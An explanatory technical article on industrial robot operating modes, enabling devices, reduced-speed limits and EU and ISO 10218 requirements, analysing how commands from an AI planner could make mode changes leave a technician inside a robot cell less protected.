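# Robot operating modes, enabling devices and reduced-speed modes when an AI planner gives the commands

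## Operating modes and the protection each one changes

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm that factories use for work such as welding, painting, assembly and machine loading. Most of these arms can injure or kill a person they strike, so factories keep people away from them. A fence surrounds the robot, a switch stops it when somebody opens the gate, and light curtains or scanners may cover the remaining openings. The area these devices protect is called the safeguarded space. The robot, its fence and the machines around it form a robot cell.

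Technicians have to do some of their work inside the fence. Teaching is the usual example. A technician enters the cell with a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit, and moves the arm in small steps until the gripper is exactly where it will later pick up a part, then stores that position in the robot's program. The technician has to stand close to the gripper to judge whether it lines up, with the gate open and the motors powered.

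Other protection has to take over at that moment. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) manual for inspectors, safety inside the cell depends on manual mode, an enabling device, reduced speed and a layout with room to move clear. The enabling device is a hand-held switch, often part of the pendant, that permits motion only while the technician holds it in its middle position. Reduced speed means at most 250 millimetres per second. The German robot maker KUKA (2019) says in the specification of its Sunrise controller that nobody can rule out unexpected motion. It gives 50 centimetres as a guide for the distance to keep from the arm, which would take two seconds to cross that distance at 250 mm/s.

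The pendant also keeps other people from starting the robot. In the manual for its OmniCore E10 controller, ABB (2025) tells technicians to always bring the pendant when they enter the safeguarded space. The purpose is to enforce a "single point of control", which means that only one source can start motion and no other source can override it.

### The three standard modes

An operating mode is a controller state that determines who may start motion, how fast the robot may move and which safeguards are active. Industrial robots commonly have three operating modes.

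In automatic mode, the robot runs its program at working speed with its safeguards active. Manual reduced-speed mode (T1) is for teaching, and the safeguards may be open. Manual high-speed mode (T2) is optional and is used to check a finished program at up to full speed while a person holds an enabling device. Both manual modes also require a hold-to-run control, which moves the robot only while someone presses it. The table below mainly follows the scheme in the industrial robot guidance from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body.

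| Mode | Safeguards | Speed | Who starts motion | What the person must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Closed and active | Programmed working speed | The program, after a start from the control panel or a connected system | Nothing |
| Manual reduced speed (T1) | May be open or inactive | At most 250 mm/s | The person with the pendant | Enabling device and hold-to-run control |
| Manual high speed (T2) | May be open or inactive in DGUV's scheme; gate closed by default at KUKA | Up to full programmed speed | The person with the pendant | Enabling device and hold-to-run control |

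The sources disagree about whether safeguards must be closed in T2, so the mode's label alone does not settle the question. DGUV allows open safeguards if the technician has a protected position, with at least half a metre between robot and fence. KUKA's default settings permit T2 only while the gate signal is present, and KUKA wants nobody inside the safeguarded space. ABB starts T2 at no more than 250 mm/s and lets the technician raise the speed in steps; releasing the enabling device, or squeezing it fully, resets the speed to the initial value. ABB's *OmniCore controller operating modes* says the company does not offer T2 in the USA or Canada.

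The T1 row also has exceptions, mostly among the lighter arms sold for work close to people. Doosan Robotics' *Mode of Robot* describes a manual mode in which the robot moves only while the user presses a button, and the user connects an enabling switch if the risk assessment calls for one. Mode names also vary. ISO (2025) listed mode requirements among the main changes when it replaced the 2011 edition of its robot safety standard, ISO 10218-1, but DGUV's guidance and the ABB and KUKA documents are based on older editions.

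### The ordinary control program and the part that supervises it

A robot controller runs two kinds of ordinary software, which ISO's draft robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) calls the task program and the control program. The task program holds the instructions for a particular job. The control program defines what the robot can do, and only the manufacturer can modify it after installation. Together they work out how each joint has to move and send the commands to the motors.

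Neither is normally good enough to protect a person. According to DGUV, the electronic control that manufacturers design for production tasks does not usually meet the safety requirements, so a second, independent system has to supervise it. This system is the safety-rated part of the controller, which its makers design and assess to a stated reliability for protecting people. It has two channels that process the same safety signals separately and compare results, so a single fault does not remove the protection. The ordinary program may command any motion, but the safety-rated part stops the robot if that motion breaks a monitored limit.

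Engineers grade the reliability of each safety function using the performance levels (PL) in ISO 13849-1, which run from a (lowest) to e (highest). To find the level a function needs, a designer estimates how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. For robots, the standard largely sets the level in advance. According to DGUV, the requirement is PL d with a structure that tolerates a single fault, unless a thorough risk assessment justifies something else. DGUV's list of safety-related parts includes gate interlocks, enabling switches, speed monitoring, the emergency stop and the mode selector switch.

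A performance level describes how reliably a function works when it is active, not whether the current mode activates it. A gate switch may reach PL d and still give a technician no protection in T1, because the controller does not evaluate the switch's signal in that mode.

Some of the protections for a technician in T1 are often not safety-rated. KUKA states that in its standard configuration the safety-rated part does not monitor the 250 mm/s limit; a customer who needs this has to add it. DGUV confirms that the older edition of the standard permitted such a design, with the enabling switch as the only safety-rated protection, if the risk assessment supported it. The hold-to-run control is weaker still. Its signal needs no fail-safe processing, and DGUV warns that after a control error the robot could start as soon as the technician presses the enabling switch, before touching the hold-to-run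 key. On a robot of this kind, ordinary software limits the speed and waits for the key, and the protection that does not depend on that software is the enabling switch.

### Gates, protective stops and resets

In automatic mode, the fence provides most of the protection, and the gate is its weak point because people have to pass through it. An interlocked gate has a switch that signals to the safety-rated part whether the gate is closed. Where the risk is higher, KUKA also recommends a lock that keeps the gate shut until the robot has safely stopped.

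Opening the gate in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot to protect people and keeps its place in the program so that work can resume from there. The robot either loses power at once (stop category 0) or brakes under control and then loses power (stop category 1). An emergency stop is a separate function that a person triggers by hand when something has gone wrong. ABB warns against using it as a substitute for safeguards.

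On ABB's controller, the company that builds the cell can set the protective-stop input as an "Automatic Stop", which acts only in automatic mode, or as a "General Stop", which also acts in manual mode. With the first setting, a scanner that detects people near the robot stops it in automatic mode but has no effect in T1. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* describes a similar exchange, in which set-up mode disables two external safety inputs and enables the three-position enabling device.

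A stop protects a person only while it lasts. If a technician walks into the cell and the gate swings shut behind them, the switch signals that the gate is closed, and a controller relying on that signal alone would resume at full speed with the technician inside. Manual reset prevents this by requiring somebody to confirm with a separate button, after the gate has closed, that the robot may run again. KUKA wants the button outside the fence, and wants the setup to let people check the danger zone before anyone presses it. The system integrator, the company that builds the robot into a cell, is responsible for this. Another KUKA input, for external safety stops, releases the robot without any acknowledgement once its signal returns, so the protection depends on which input is used.

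One of OSHA's accident examples shows the same danger with a sensor instead of the gate. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding among the possible causes. It allows servicing in automatic mode only with a safeguard that either prevents operation or stops the robot and prevents a restart.

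### Where a planner's commands enter

A planner is software, here usually an AI model, that decides what a robot does next and sends commands to its controller. The nearest term in ISO's draft vocabulary is "task planning", which means turning a task into a procedure of subtasks and motions, whether a person or an autonomous system does it. A planner asked to empty a crate might choose which part to take first, where to grip it and where to put it down, then send the resulting program or series of movements to the controller.

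These commands enter the non-safety-rated part of the controller. They replace a human programmer's program or an operator's start signal, and the safety-rated part supervises the resulting motion as it would any other. If a planner chooses a bad movement, the same limits should therefore apply as if a programmer had made that mistake, provided the limits are active.

Automatic mode is the natural mode for commands from an AI planner. ABB lists loading, starting, stopping and modifying programs through remote clients among the normal tasks of that mode. In the industrial communication standard OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's *OperationalModeEnumeration* has a separate entry, "automatic external", for automatic mode under outside control. That control may come from a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that coordinates the machines in a plant. However, nobody can be sure where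 the next command in automatic mode will come from. ABB (2020) states in an operating manual that it cannot guarantee a single point of control in this mode, because external clients can connect to the controller.

Manual mode limits remote control of the robot. According to an older manual page for ABB robots, *Work inside the manipulator's working range*, setting the selector to manual makes the enabling device operative and blocks operation from a computer link or a remote control panel. KUKA's manual modes are less strict. No motion can start unless somebody holds an enabling switch, but engineering tools on the network can still change programs, outputs and parameters without anyone inside the cell noticing. KUKA tells users not to make such changes in these modes, which is weaker protection than a block in the controller.

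A planner's program can also run in T1 for routine testing, since KUKA requires users to test every new or modified program in that mode first. The technician runs it slowly with a hand on the enabling device, which is a sensible use of the mode. The rule works less well when the planner composes a new sequence for every crate, because nobody can test each one in advance.

### What a change of mode exchanges

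The manual mode T1 suspends the fence, so the gate can be open and the sensors inactive, but it adds a speed limit and an enabling device, which is a switch that a person has to hold. Automatic mode restores the fence and drops both of the other measures. Universal Robots' *Operational Mode* states that the enabling device on the company's arms has no effect in automatic mode, so a technician who lets go of it there would not stop the robot.

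Whether a mode is safe depends on where the person is standing. Automatic mode protects someone outside a closed fence very well. Someone inside is protected only by whatever still detects them or holds the robot stopped, such as an open gate or a pending reset. Collaborative applications complicate this because the robot may work among people under stored speed and force limits, but there too the protection depends on which settings are active. T1 suits a person inside who is holding an enabling device. It gives less protection to a colleague who has followed them in without one, which is why KUKA requires an enabling device for each person in the cell.

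A planner might therefore endanger a technician without commanding any forbidden movement. A motion at full working speed is acceptable behind a closed fence, but it could be fatal if the controller had just changed from T1 to automatic mode with the technician still beside the arm. The safety-rated part could be working correctly and still not protect the technician, because it would be enforcing the protections for automatic mode.

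On many robots a person has to turn a key to change the operating mode, which a planner cannot do. Other designs let software change it. On Universal Robots' arms, a user can set the mode from the pendant or through the Dashboard Server, a network service, unless the integrator has fitted an external selector, which then controls the modes. *Operating mode*, from SEW-Eurodrive, a German maker of drives and robot controllers, describes a similar arrangement. If the machine has a robot safety controller, a selector switch connected to it specifies the mode; otherwise, the process controller may do so. Can software alone change which protection applies while a person is present?

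## What standards and European law require of mode selection

A robot sold in the European Union must comply with a law that sets broad safety aims for all machinery. The technical standard ISO 10218 turns these aims into detailed requirements for industrial robots. Following the standard is voluntary, but if a manufacturer does so, its robot is presumed to comply with the law.

The European Union's Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), applies until 19 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces it on 20 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) confirms that date.

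### The selector and the four conditions for an open guard

Section 1.2.5 of Annex III to the Regulation (consolidated text of 29 May 2026) governs mode selection. The selected mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. If the modes need different protective measures or work procedures, as T1 and automatic mode do, the manufacturer must fit a mode selector that can be locked in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. With a key switch, a technician can lock the robot in T1 and take the key into the cell.

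European Union law allows another selection method to replace the selector if that method restricts certain functions of the machine to certain categories of operator. A login that only trained programmers hold would be an example. Section 1.2.5 does not require the alternative to be a physical device or to be located at the robot.

The rest of the section deals with machines that have to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, which is the situation in T1. The selector must then do four things simultaneously:

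1. disable all other modes;
2. permit hazardous functions only through control devices that somebody has to keep operating;
3. permit hazardous functions only in reduced-risk conditions, while preventing hazards from linked sequences;
4. prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, whether on purpose or by accident.

The second condition corresponds to the controls a technician has to hold in T1, and the third to T1's speed limit. An example of a linked sequence is a clamp that closes automatically when the robot reaches a certain position. The fourth condition covers the kind of event in OSHA's reflector accident, although that robot was in automatic mode. The word "simultaneously" also applies to the change of mode, so a controller that ignored the gate first and imposed the speed limit a moment later would not comply.

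If a design cannot meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other protective measures that ensure a safe zone for the person intervening. Manual high-speed mode (T2) probably depends on this clause, because full working speed is hard to describe as a reduced-risk condition. DGUV requires a protected position in T2, which fits this reading.

The law treats operation with open guards as a fallback. Under section 1.6.1, technicians should be able to adjust and maintain a machine while it is stationary, from points outside the danger zone. The section refers to the open-guard conditions of 1.2.5 only where technical reasons make this impossible.

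### What the Regulation adds to the Directive

Section 1.2.5 is worded almost the same in both laws. The Regulation changes "must" to "shall" and mentions "related products" alongside machinery. A selector that satisfies section 1.2.5 of the Directive should therefore also satisfy that section of the Regulation.

The larger changes are in section 1.2.1, on the reliability of control systems. In 2006 the European Union required that faults, logic errors and foreseeable human errors should not lead to hazardous situations. The Regulation keeps these aims and adds that the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase.

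The Regulation also has new rules for control systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Separate requirements cover software corruption and malicious interference.

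### The legal standing of ISO 10218

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into cells. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in February 2025. The European standards body CEN adopted Part 1 without modification as *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025). An annex to the European version pairs section 1.2.5 of the Directive with clause 5.2.7 of the standard, "Modes". Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a manufacturer that complies with that clause is presumed to conform to section 1.2.5.

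The European Commission listed both parts of the standard only on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, a copyright question arising from a European Court of Justice ruling had put the listing in doubt. The listing is under the Directive, and the Commission repeals that list on 20 January 2027, about four and a half months later. The standard needs a new listing to give the same presumption under the Regulation.

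The 2025 edition of Part 1 has a European status, since CEN has adopted it and the Commission has listed it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), an otherwise useful comparison of the two editions, incorrectly describes it as an international document without mandatory regional endorsement. CEN gives its members until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, and robots built to the 2011 edition will remain in factories after that.

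### Choosing a mode and activating it

Clause 5.2.7 distinguishes manual, manual high-speed and automatic mode more strictly than the 2011 edition did. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it defines more precisely how each mode becomes active, which restrictions apply and which functions must be working.

The drafting committee also distinguished selecting a mode from activating it. Only activation counts as a safety function, according to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an account of the draft by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardization. Selection is the request for a mode, such as a turn of a switch or a tap on a menu, and activation is the step in which the controller puts that mode's protections into force. A touchscreen menu would then need no safety rating of its own, provided the activation is safety-rated. DGUV's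 guidance on the older edition, by contrast, counts the mode selector switch among the safety-related parts.

KAN expects the new requirements to prevent hazards from incorrect mode selection without complex additional measures on the programming devices. Whether they do will depend on the conditions for activating a mode. If the safety-rated part applies any mode that ordinary software requests, it will apply wrong ones too. It would need a further condition, such as confirmation from a person at the robot, to reject a request that is valid in form but dangerous at that moment.

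### Monitored speed and the two robot classes

The most important change for a technician in T1 is in how the speed limit is enforced. Under the 2011 edition, ordinary software could enforce the limit, as in KUKA's standard configuration. Clause 5.5.3 of the 2025 edition covers speed-limit monitoring, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as a safety function that continuously checks the speed and keeps the robot within the limit.

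Christian Leng, a safety specialist at the Austrian automation company KEBA, said in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) that the speed of Class II robots must now be safely monitored in manual reduced-speed mode. He was speaking about the draft, a year before publication, and KEBA sells monitoring products of this kind. However, the published Part 2 is consistent with his statement. In the excerpt that IBF Solutions reproduces, reduced speed is a mandatory safety function with a default of PL d, and the integrator may set an application's limit no higher than 250 mm/s.

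A robot is Class I if its moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, its maximum force is at most 50 N and its speed is at most 250 mm/s. Hartmann and colleagues report that a robot exceeding these values is Class II. A very light arm that can move at 500 mm/s is therefore Class II. Umbreit expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be Class II, and only very weak ones that pose no significant hazard to be Class I.

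The safety functions of Class II robots generally need PL d, while PL b is enough for Class I. The lower grade is easier to accept because a Class I robot cannot exceed 250 mm/s in any mode. A wrong change from T1 to automatic mode would therefore not allow a higher speed, but it could still remove the need for an enabling device.

The 2025 edition also relaxes one requirement. The 2011 edition required PL d with category 3, a structure in which a single fault does not remove the protection. KEBA reports that the draft of the 2025 edition accepted, as an alternative to category 3, designs with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. Markus Winter, Leng's colleague, wondered whether this would lead to robots with a single safety channel. In Part 2, the performance levels are now defaults that a designer can depart from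 after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

| Subject | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a mode | Selector switch is a safety-related part, according to DGUV | Only activation is a safety function, according to KAN on the draft |
| Speed limit in T1 | Could rest on ordinary software if the risk assessment supported it | Safely monitored on Class II robots, according to KEBA on the draft; mandatory in Part 2 |
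| Usual performance level | PL d for all robots | PL d for Class II, PL b for Class I |
| Redundant structure | Category 3 | No longer a blanket requirement, according to IBF Solutions |

### Enabling devices, high-speed checks and cableless pendants

Part 2 of the 2025 edition lists the enabling function as "conditional", meaning that a cell needs it only under certain conditions. It is meant to trigger a protective stop, and its default level is PL d. The emergency stop has a lower default, PL c, which fits its legal role as a backup to other safeguards. A technician in T1, by contrast, relies on the enabling device throughout the work. Speed monitoring is also at PL d, so a technician beside a new Class II robot should have two safety-rated protections where some older robots provided one.

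Manual high-speed mode (T2) remains optional. According to KAN, only manual and automatic modes are mandatory for every robot. When technicians use T2 on more than one robot in a cell, DGUV requires a safe place for each operator to stand and warns of a high risk where the robots' ranges of motion overlap. This warning comes from guidance on the older edition of the standard, but the hazard is the same under the newer one.

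Teach pendants without a cable can lose their connection. The Directive requires the machine to stop automatically when it does not receive correct control signals, including when communication is lost. The Regulation requires only that a failed or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. In principle this leaves manufacturers more freedom, but when a technician is standing next to a moving arm, it is difficult to think of a safe response other than a stop. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of Part 1 adds IEC 62745, a standard on cableless control, to its normative references.

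### Whether an access code may replace the key

A physical key or an access code can restrict who can change the mode, and products of both kinds are on the market. Neither the Directive nor the Regulation mentions codes by name, but both permit them in substance, since a code can limit functions to certain categories of operator.

What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires is less certain. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article by the American standards institute ANSI, states that another means of selection, such as access codes, may replace the lockable selector. This is weak evidence for the new wording, because the passage may be left over from an article about the old standard. The article gives the standard the title "Robots And Robotic Devices", which ISO no longer uses for Part 1, and describes a scope that resembles the 2011 edition's. Hartmann and colleagues found a different and much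 more detailed list of exclusions in the 2025 edition.

Two other facts make it likely that ISO 10218-1:2025 still permits access codes, as European law does. Clause 5.2.7 is supposed to cover section 1.2.5 of the Directive, which contains the alternative to a selector. The draft also removed mode selection from the safety functions, and it would be strange to do that and still require a key. Neither fact is conclusive, because a standard can be stricter than the law it supports, so a manufacturer should check clause 5.2.7 before relying on access codes.

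### The requirements applied to a planner

Most of section 1.2.5 applies whatever the source of a command. While the selector is set to T1, a planner's command cannot lawfully restore the behaviour of automatic mode. A planner can supply the program in T1, but a person must hold the control to keep the robot moving. The European Union describes control devices in section 1.2.2 as visible and deliberately operated, with travel and resistance suited to the action. This description fits a button or lever, but not a repeated network message from a planner.

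The condition about sensors could restrict a planner more than it restricts conventional programs. Suppose a planner receives camera images and starts a movement when it detects a part held out to the robot. With the guard open, a technician might trigger the movement by lifting a hand in front of the camera. If the camera counts as one of the machine's sensors, the fourth condition prohibits this arrangement in T1, even if the movement is slow.

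The rules on control positions also apply to software. Section 1.2.2 requires that using one control position exclude the use of the others, except for stopping. KAN reports that the new ISO requirement expressly includes control stations for remote access, and ISO lists "single-point-of-control" among the safety functions in Part 1. A planner on the network should therefore be unable to start the robot while the pendant is in control.

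The source of the command first matters in section 1.2.3, which covers starting. As a rule, a machine may start only when someone voluntarily actuates a control device, and the same applies to a restart or a significant change in operating conditions. In automatic mode, a machine may start or change operating conditions without human intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. This exception allows a planner to start one job after another.

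The exception does not obviously cover the switch from T1 to automatic mode, because the robot is not yet functioning in automatic mode when the request arrives. If the switch is a significant change in operating conditions, which seems a natural reading, somebody has to make it deliberately. However, the section also lets a device other than the intended one make such a change if no hazard results, and a manufacturer might argue that a software command qualifies when the cell is empty and the gate closed. The manufacturer would still have to rule out the case in which a technician is inside the cell.

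A planner also removes the operator's check of the danger zone, which the law normally relies on. From each control position, the operator should be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone. Otherwise, the control system has to prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, a sound or light has to warn people early enough for them to leave or prevent the start. Unless a planner can reliably detect people, it cannot take over the operator's check, and the protection has to come from the interlocks or, failing that, the warning.

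The new rule against modifying settings clearly prohibits a planner from raising the T1 speed limit. It less clearly prohibits a planner from selecting another mode, because the manufacturer has already assessed the settings of both modes and neither set changes. The technical counterpart in ISO 10218-1 has the same gap. Hartmann and colleagues report new principles for configuring safety parameters, including checksums, which are short values calculated from the stored settings to reveal alterations. A checksum would not reveal a change of mode that left the settings untouched.

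The rules on self-evolving systems may not help much either. They might not cover a model that no longer learns once it is in service, or a planner that runs on a separate computer and only sends programs to the robot. For the systems they do cover, the rules limit the task and movement space. A planned movement could stay within both limits and still be dangerous because it runs at full speed next to a technician. Section 1.1.9 sets a broader duty that connecting another device, including a remote one that communicates with the machine, must not lead to a hazardous situation. This duty applies to any planner, but it leaves the manufacturer to work out how to prevent a dangerous mode change.

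The alternative to a lockable selector depends most on a person being at the controls. The Directive defines an operator as the person or persons who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move machinery, so "categories of operator" are groups of people. An access code identifies such a group only while its members alone can enter it. If an engineer stores the code in a system the planner can use, the controller may accept the planner's request as if a trained technician had made it. The selection method then no longer restricts the function to the people it was intended for, because the planner is not an operator. A manufacturer who relies on codes would need a further barrier, such as a controller that accepts them only from a panel at the robot and never over the network.

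## Which mode changes would leave a person less protected

A mode change endangers a person when it removes the condition that was keeping the robot still or slow beside them. A small state model helps find such changes by listing the situations the robot cell can be in and the events that lead from one to another. Each situation consists of the operating mode, whether the gate is open or closed, whether the reset is done or pending, and whether a person is inside the fence.

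### The conditions for motion

In each mode, the robot can move only if several conditions are met at the same time. The conditions below come from the mode table in DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), plus the reset that KUKA requires after a gate has opened.

- **Automatic:** the gate is closed, somebody has reset the safeguard since it last opened, and the program or planner commands a motion.
- **T1:** somebody holds the enabling device in its middle position, a motion command is present, and the speed is at most 250 mm/s.
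- **T2:** somebody holds the enabling device and a motion command is present. KUKA's default settings also require the gate signal.

The robot needs a motion command to move in any of the three modes. The planner supplies these commands, so a cautious analysis assumes that one is always pending. Under that assumption, only the gate and the reset prevent motion in automatic mode, and only the enabling device prevents it in the two manual modes. The speed limit in T1 does not prevent motion, but it gives the technician time to react.

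In the table, the unwanted mode change is the first failure, and the last column lists a second failure that would make the situation dangerous.

| Change | Where people are | Barrier that remains | Second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic to T1 | Nobody inside | Enabling device, which nobody is holding | Switch fixed in position when somebody later walks in |
| Automatic to T1 | Person inside | Enabling device | Fixed switch, or a colleague outside who presses it |
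| T1 to T2 | Nobody inside | Fence and enabling device | Somebody walks in through a gate that the controller ignores |
| T1 to T2 | Person inside | Enabling device; also the open gate where T2 requires a closed one | Technician does not notice the change and carries on; where T2 requires a closed gate, it has also shut and somebody has reset it |
| T1 to automatic | Nobody inside | Gate interlock and reset | Gate switch does not signal that the gate has opened |
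| T1 to automatic | Person inside | Open gate, then the pending reset | Gate closes behind the technician and somebody resets without looking |

Of the remaining mode changes, switching from T2 to automatic removes the enabling device, just as switching from T1 to automatic does. Switching from T2 to T1 only adds a speed limit. Switching from automatic to T2 is like switching from automatic to T1, but without the speed limit.

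### Automatic to T1

If nobody is inside, the main effect of this change is lost production time. KUKA's controller triggers a safety stop whenever the mode changes during operation, and users cannot remove that trigger. Without the stop, the arm might finish a fast movement when opening the gate would no longer stop it.

Switching from automatic mode to T1 while a person is inside the cell can reduce protection, even though T1 is slower. Suppose a worker opens the gate in automatic mode to free a jammed part and leaves the pendant outside. The open gate keeps the robot stopped. If the mode changes to T1, the open gate no longer does this, and only the unpressed enabling device keeps the robot from moving. A colleague who picks up the pendant and presses the enabling device could set the arm moving, although at no more than 250 mm/s.

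An enabling switch that has jammed or been taped down would have the same effect, even without a colleague. KUKA forbids taping the switch down, but the accident records discussed later show that it happens. If a switch jams in the middle position, KUKA tells the technician to squeeze another enabling switch fully, press the emergency stop or release the Start key. The worker at the jammed part has no pendant, so they can only press an emergency stop, if one is within reach.

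Universal Robots guards against this by requiring the user, after a change from automatic to manual mode, to release the enabling device completely and press it again before the robot can move. If the switch was already fixed in the middle position, it is never released, so the arm stays still. DGUV also requires that the switch not enable motion again when a hand relaxes from the fully squeezed position back to the middle. Neither measure helps if the switch becomes stuck after a normal press.

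### T1 to T2

The enabling device does not prevent motion after this change, because the technician is already holding it, as the work requires. Even if every component works, the technician is at risk if they do not notice the new mode and continue the test, expecting the arm to move slowly.

A KUKA robot stops when the mode changes, which helps here because the technician has to restart the motion and has a moment to read the display. DGUV's guidance also requires an extra button press to select the high speed, and that selection lapses once the enabling switch has been inactive for more than five minutes. DGUV says this timer is not a safety function. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022), a set of slides on the draft of the new standard, lists a time limit for manual high speed as a safety function, but at PL a, the lowest grade. The button press is probably the better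 protection against a planner, provided software cannot imitate it.

Where T2 requires a closed gate, the robot would stop if the controller switched to T2 while a technician was working beside an open one. The robot could move at high speed only after the gate had closed and somebody had reset it. Where T2 allows an open gate, DGUV relies instead on the technician being in a protected position. Changing the mode does not move the technician there, so someone who was checking a gripper in T1 is still beside it when the controller switches to T2.

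The new edition of ISO 10218 may remove the open-gate variant. According to KAN, it no longer permits manual high-speed operation with protective devices partly deactivated. Nelson Shea, responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots, lists manual high speed (T2) as an option in the same draft, with more rigorous safeguarding. It seems most likely that T2 remains but its safeguards have to stay active, which would be consistent with both accounts. The change would not affect existing robots, because ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of Part 1, does not apply to robots made before it was published.

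### T1 to automatic

This change has the worst possible outcome, because it removes the speed limit and the enabling device at once. While the gate is open, however, the robot cannot move at all, so for the moment the technician is better protected than in T1. The danger arises when the gate closes:

1. A technician is teaching the robot in T1 with the gate open.
2. Somebody, or some software, changes the mode to automatic. The robot stays still because the gate is open.
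3. The gate swings shut, or a passing colleague closes it.
4. Somebody outside presses the reset button without seeing the technician.
5. The planner's next command moves the arm at working speed.

The reset in step 4 is the last protective step, but not every safety input requires it. RobCo offers one safeguard stop that needs a reset button and another that lets the robot resume by itself, and it restricts the second to "suitable safety devices". A scanner that keeps detecting a person for as long as they are inside might qualify, but a gate switch would not, because it signals only that the gate is closed. If an integrator connected a gate switch to the self-resetting input, closing the gate would let the robot resume without the reset in step 4.

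In T1 the controller may ignore the gate signal, so it might not register that the gate has been open. When someone switches back to automatic mode, a badly designed system could then treat the last reset as still valid. KUKA's arrangement, if the integrator follows it, avoids this by keeping the signal absent once the gate has opened until somebody sets it again with a separate device, whatever the mode. An integrator can test this by opening and closing the gate in T1, selecting automatic mode and checking that the robot waits for a reset.

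According to Nelson Shea's slides, the draft requires a reliability of PL d for mode activation and the enabling function, but only PL b for the restart interlock, which prevents the robot from restarting by itself, and PL a for the reset. The published figures may differ. The lower levels are reasonable when the reset is a precaution and the cell is almost always empty, but less so when a technician is behind a closed gate with only the interlock and reset for protection. Performance levels also don't account for someone pressing the reset button without looking into the cell.

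In a conventional cell, an operator often has to press a start button after the reset, which may give one more chance to notice the technician. ISO's 2025 edition covers modes and the means of initiating automatic operation in separate clauses, so selecting automatic mode need not start automatic operation. A planner could remove the pause before starting by sending its next command as soon as it receives the reset. An integrator could restore the pause by requiring a person to start the robot after every manual intervention.

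Universal Robots tells users to restore any suspended safeguards before they select automatic mode, and to mount an external mode selector outside the safeguarded space. Both instructions assume that the person who changes the mode has checked the cell or can at least see into it. If a planner requests the change over a network, there may be no such person.

If nobody is inside, switching from T1 to automatic only returns the robot to production. The gate interlock then protects anyone who tries to enter. A fault in the gate switch would be dangerous whether or not the mode had just changed.

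### A stray command in T1

A planner might also move the robot at the wrong moment without a mode change. In T1 the hold-to-run signal need not be fail-safe. DGUV warns that a fault that has built up over time can therefore start the arm as soon as the technician squeezes the enabling switch. It says robots must not be designed to start this way, and it wants training courses to warn employees that this can happen.

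KUKA's manual makes the same distinction. Releasing the enabling switch triggers a "safety stop 1", whereas releasing the Start key triggers an ordinary category 1 stop. SEW-Eurodrive warns more generally that functions without a safety rating can cause unsafe robot movements, which could kill or severely injure someone.

Any stray command that reaches the ordinary control program could have the same effect as the faulty key. It might be left over from automatic mode, or the planner might send it because it has received no signal that a technician is at work. The controller should reject the command, since the pendant is in control in T1. According to Nelson Shea's slides, though, the draft requires only PL a for single point of control, the function that excludes other sources of commands. The enabling device has PL d, but it won't prevent the arm from starting while the technician holds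 the switch in the position that permits motion. It can stop the arm once the technician lets go.

Some robots do not require a hold-to-run control at low speed. *Emergency stops*, a section of an older ABB manual, requires it only at the 100% setting. Below 250 mm/s, the technician starts the program from the pendant with the enabling device activated. The running program then supplies the commands, so the robot can move unexpectedly without a fault in the hold-to-run signal. *Safe Working Procedures*, from another older ABB manual, warns that external signals can change a program's pattern of movement without warning. A planner that influences a running program through such signals would be a modern example. The manual position blocks operation from a computer link, but it may not stop a program on the controller from reading its inputs.

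The simplest remedy is to disconnect the planner from motion control whenever the robot is in a manual mode, and to delete its queued commands. If the technician wants to test a planned sequence, the controller can load it as a program that does not change while it runs.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

Once the arm has started unexpectedly, the technician's protection in T1 depends on distance. The arm travels at full speed until braking begins, and then slows down. If it slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half the initial speed, so

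distance = speed × reaction time + ½ × speed × stopping time

Here, reaction time runs from the start of the movement until the brakes act. It includes the time the technician needs to notice the movement and let go, plus the controller's delay. Stopping time is how long the arm then takes to come to rest. DGUV defines stopping time more broadly, to include the controller's delay. The values below, 0.6 s and 0.3 s, are illustrative; measured human reaction times come later.

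| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mm/s | 150 mm | 37.5 mm | about 188 mm |
| 2,000 mm/s | 1,200 mm | 300 mm | 1,500 mm |

A technician standing 50 centimetres from the arm would have about 31 centimetres to spare at 250 mm/s. At 2,000 mm/s, the arm would cover the 50 centimetres in a quarter of a second, before the technician had reacted. An enabling device therefore gives a person close to the arm little protection at full speed, even if it works perfectly.

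Most of the distance comes from the reaction time, so better brakes would help much less than a slower arm or a quicker release. Each extra tenth of a second adds 25 mm at the lower speed and 200 mm at the higher one.

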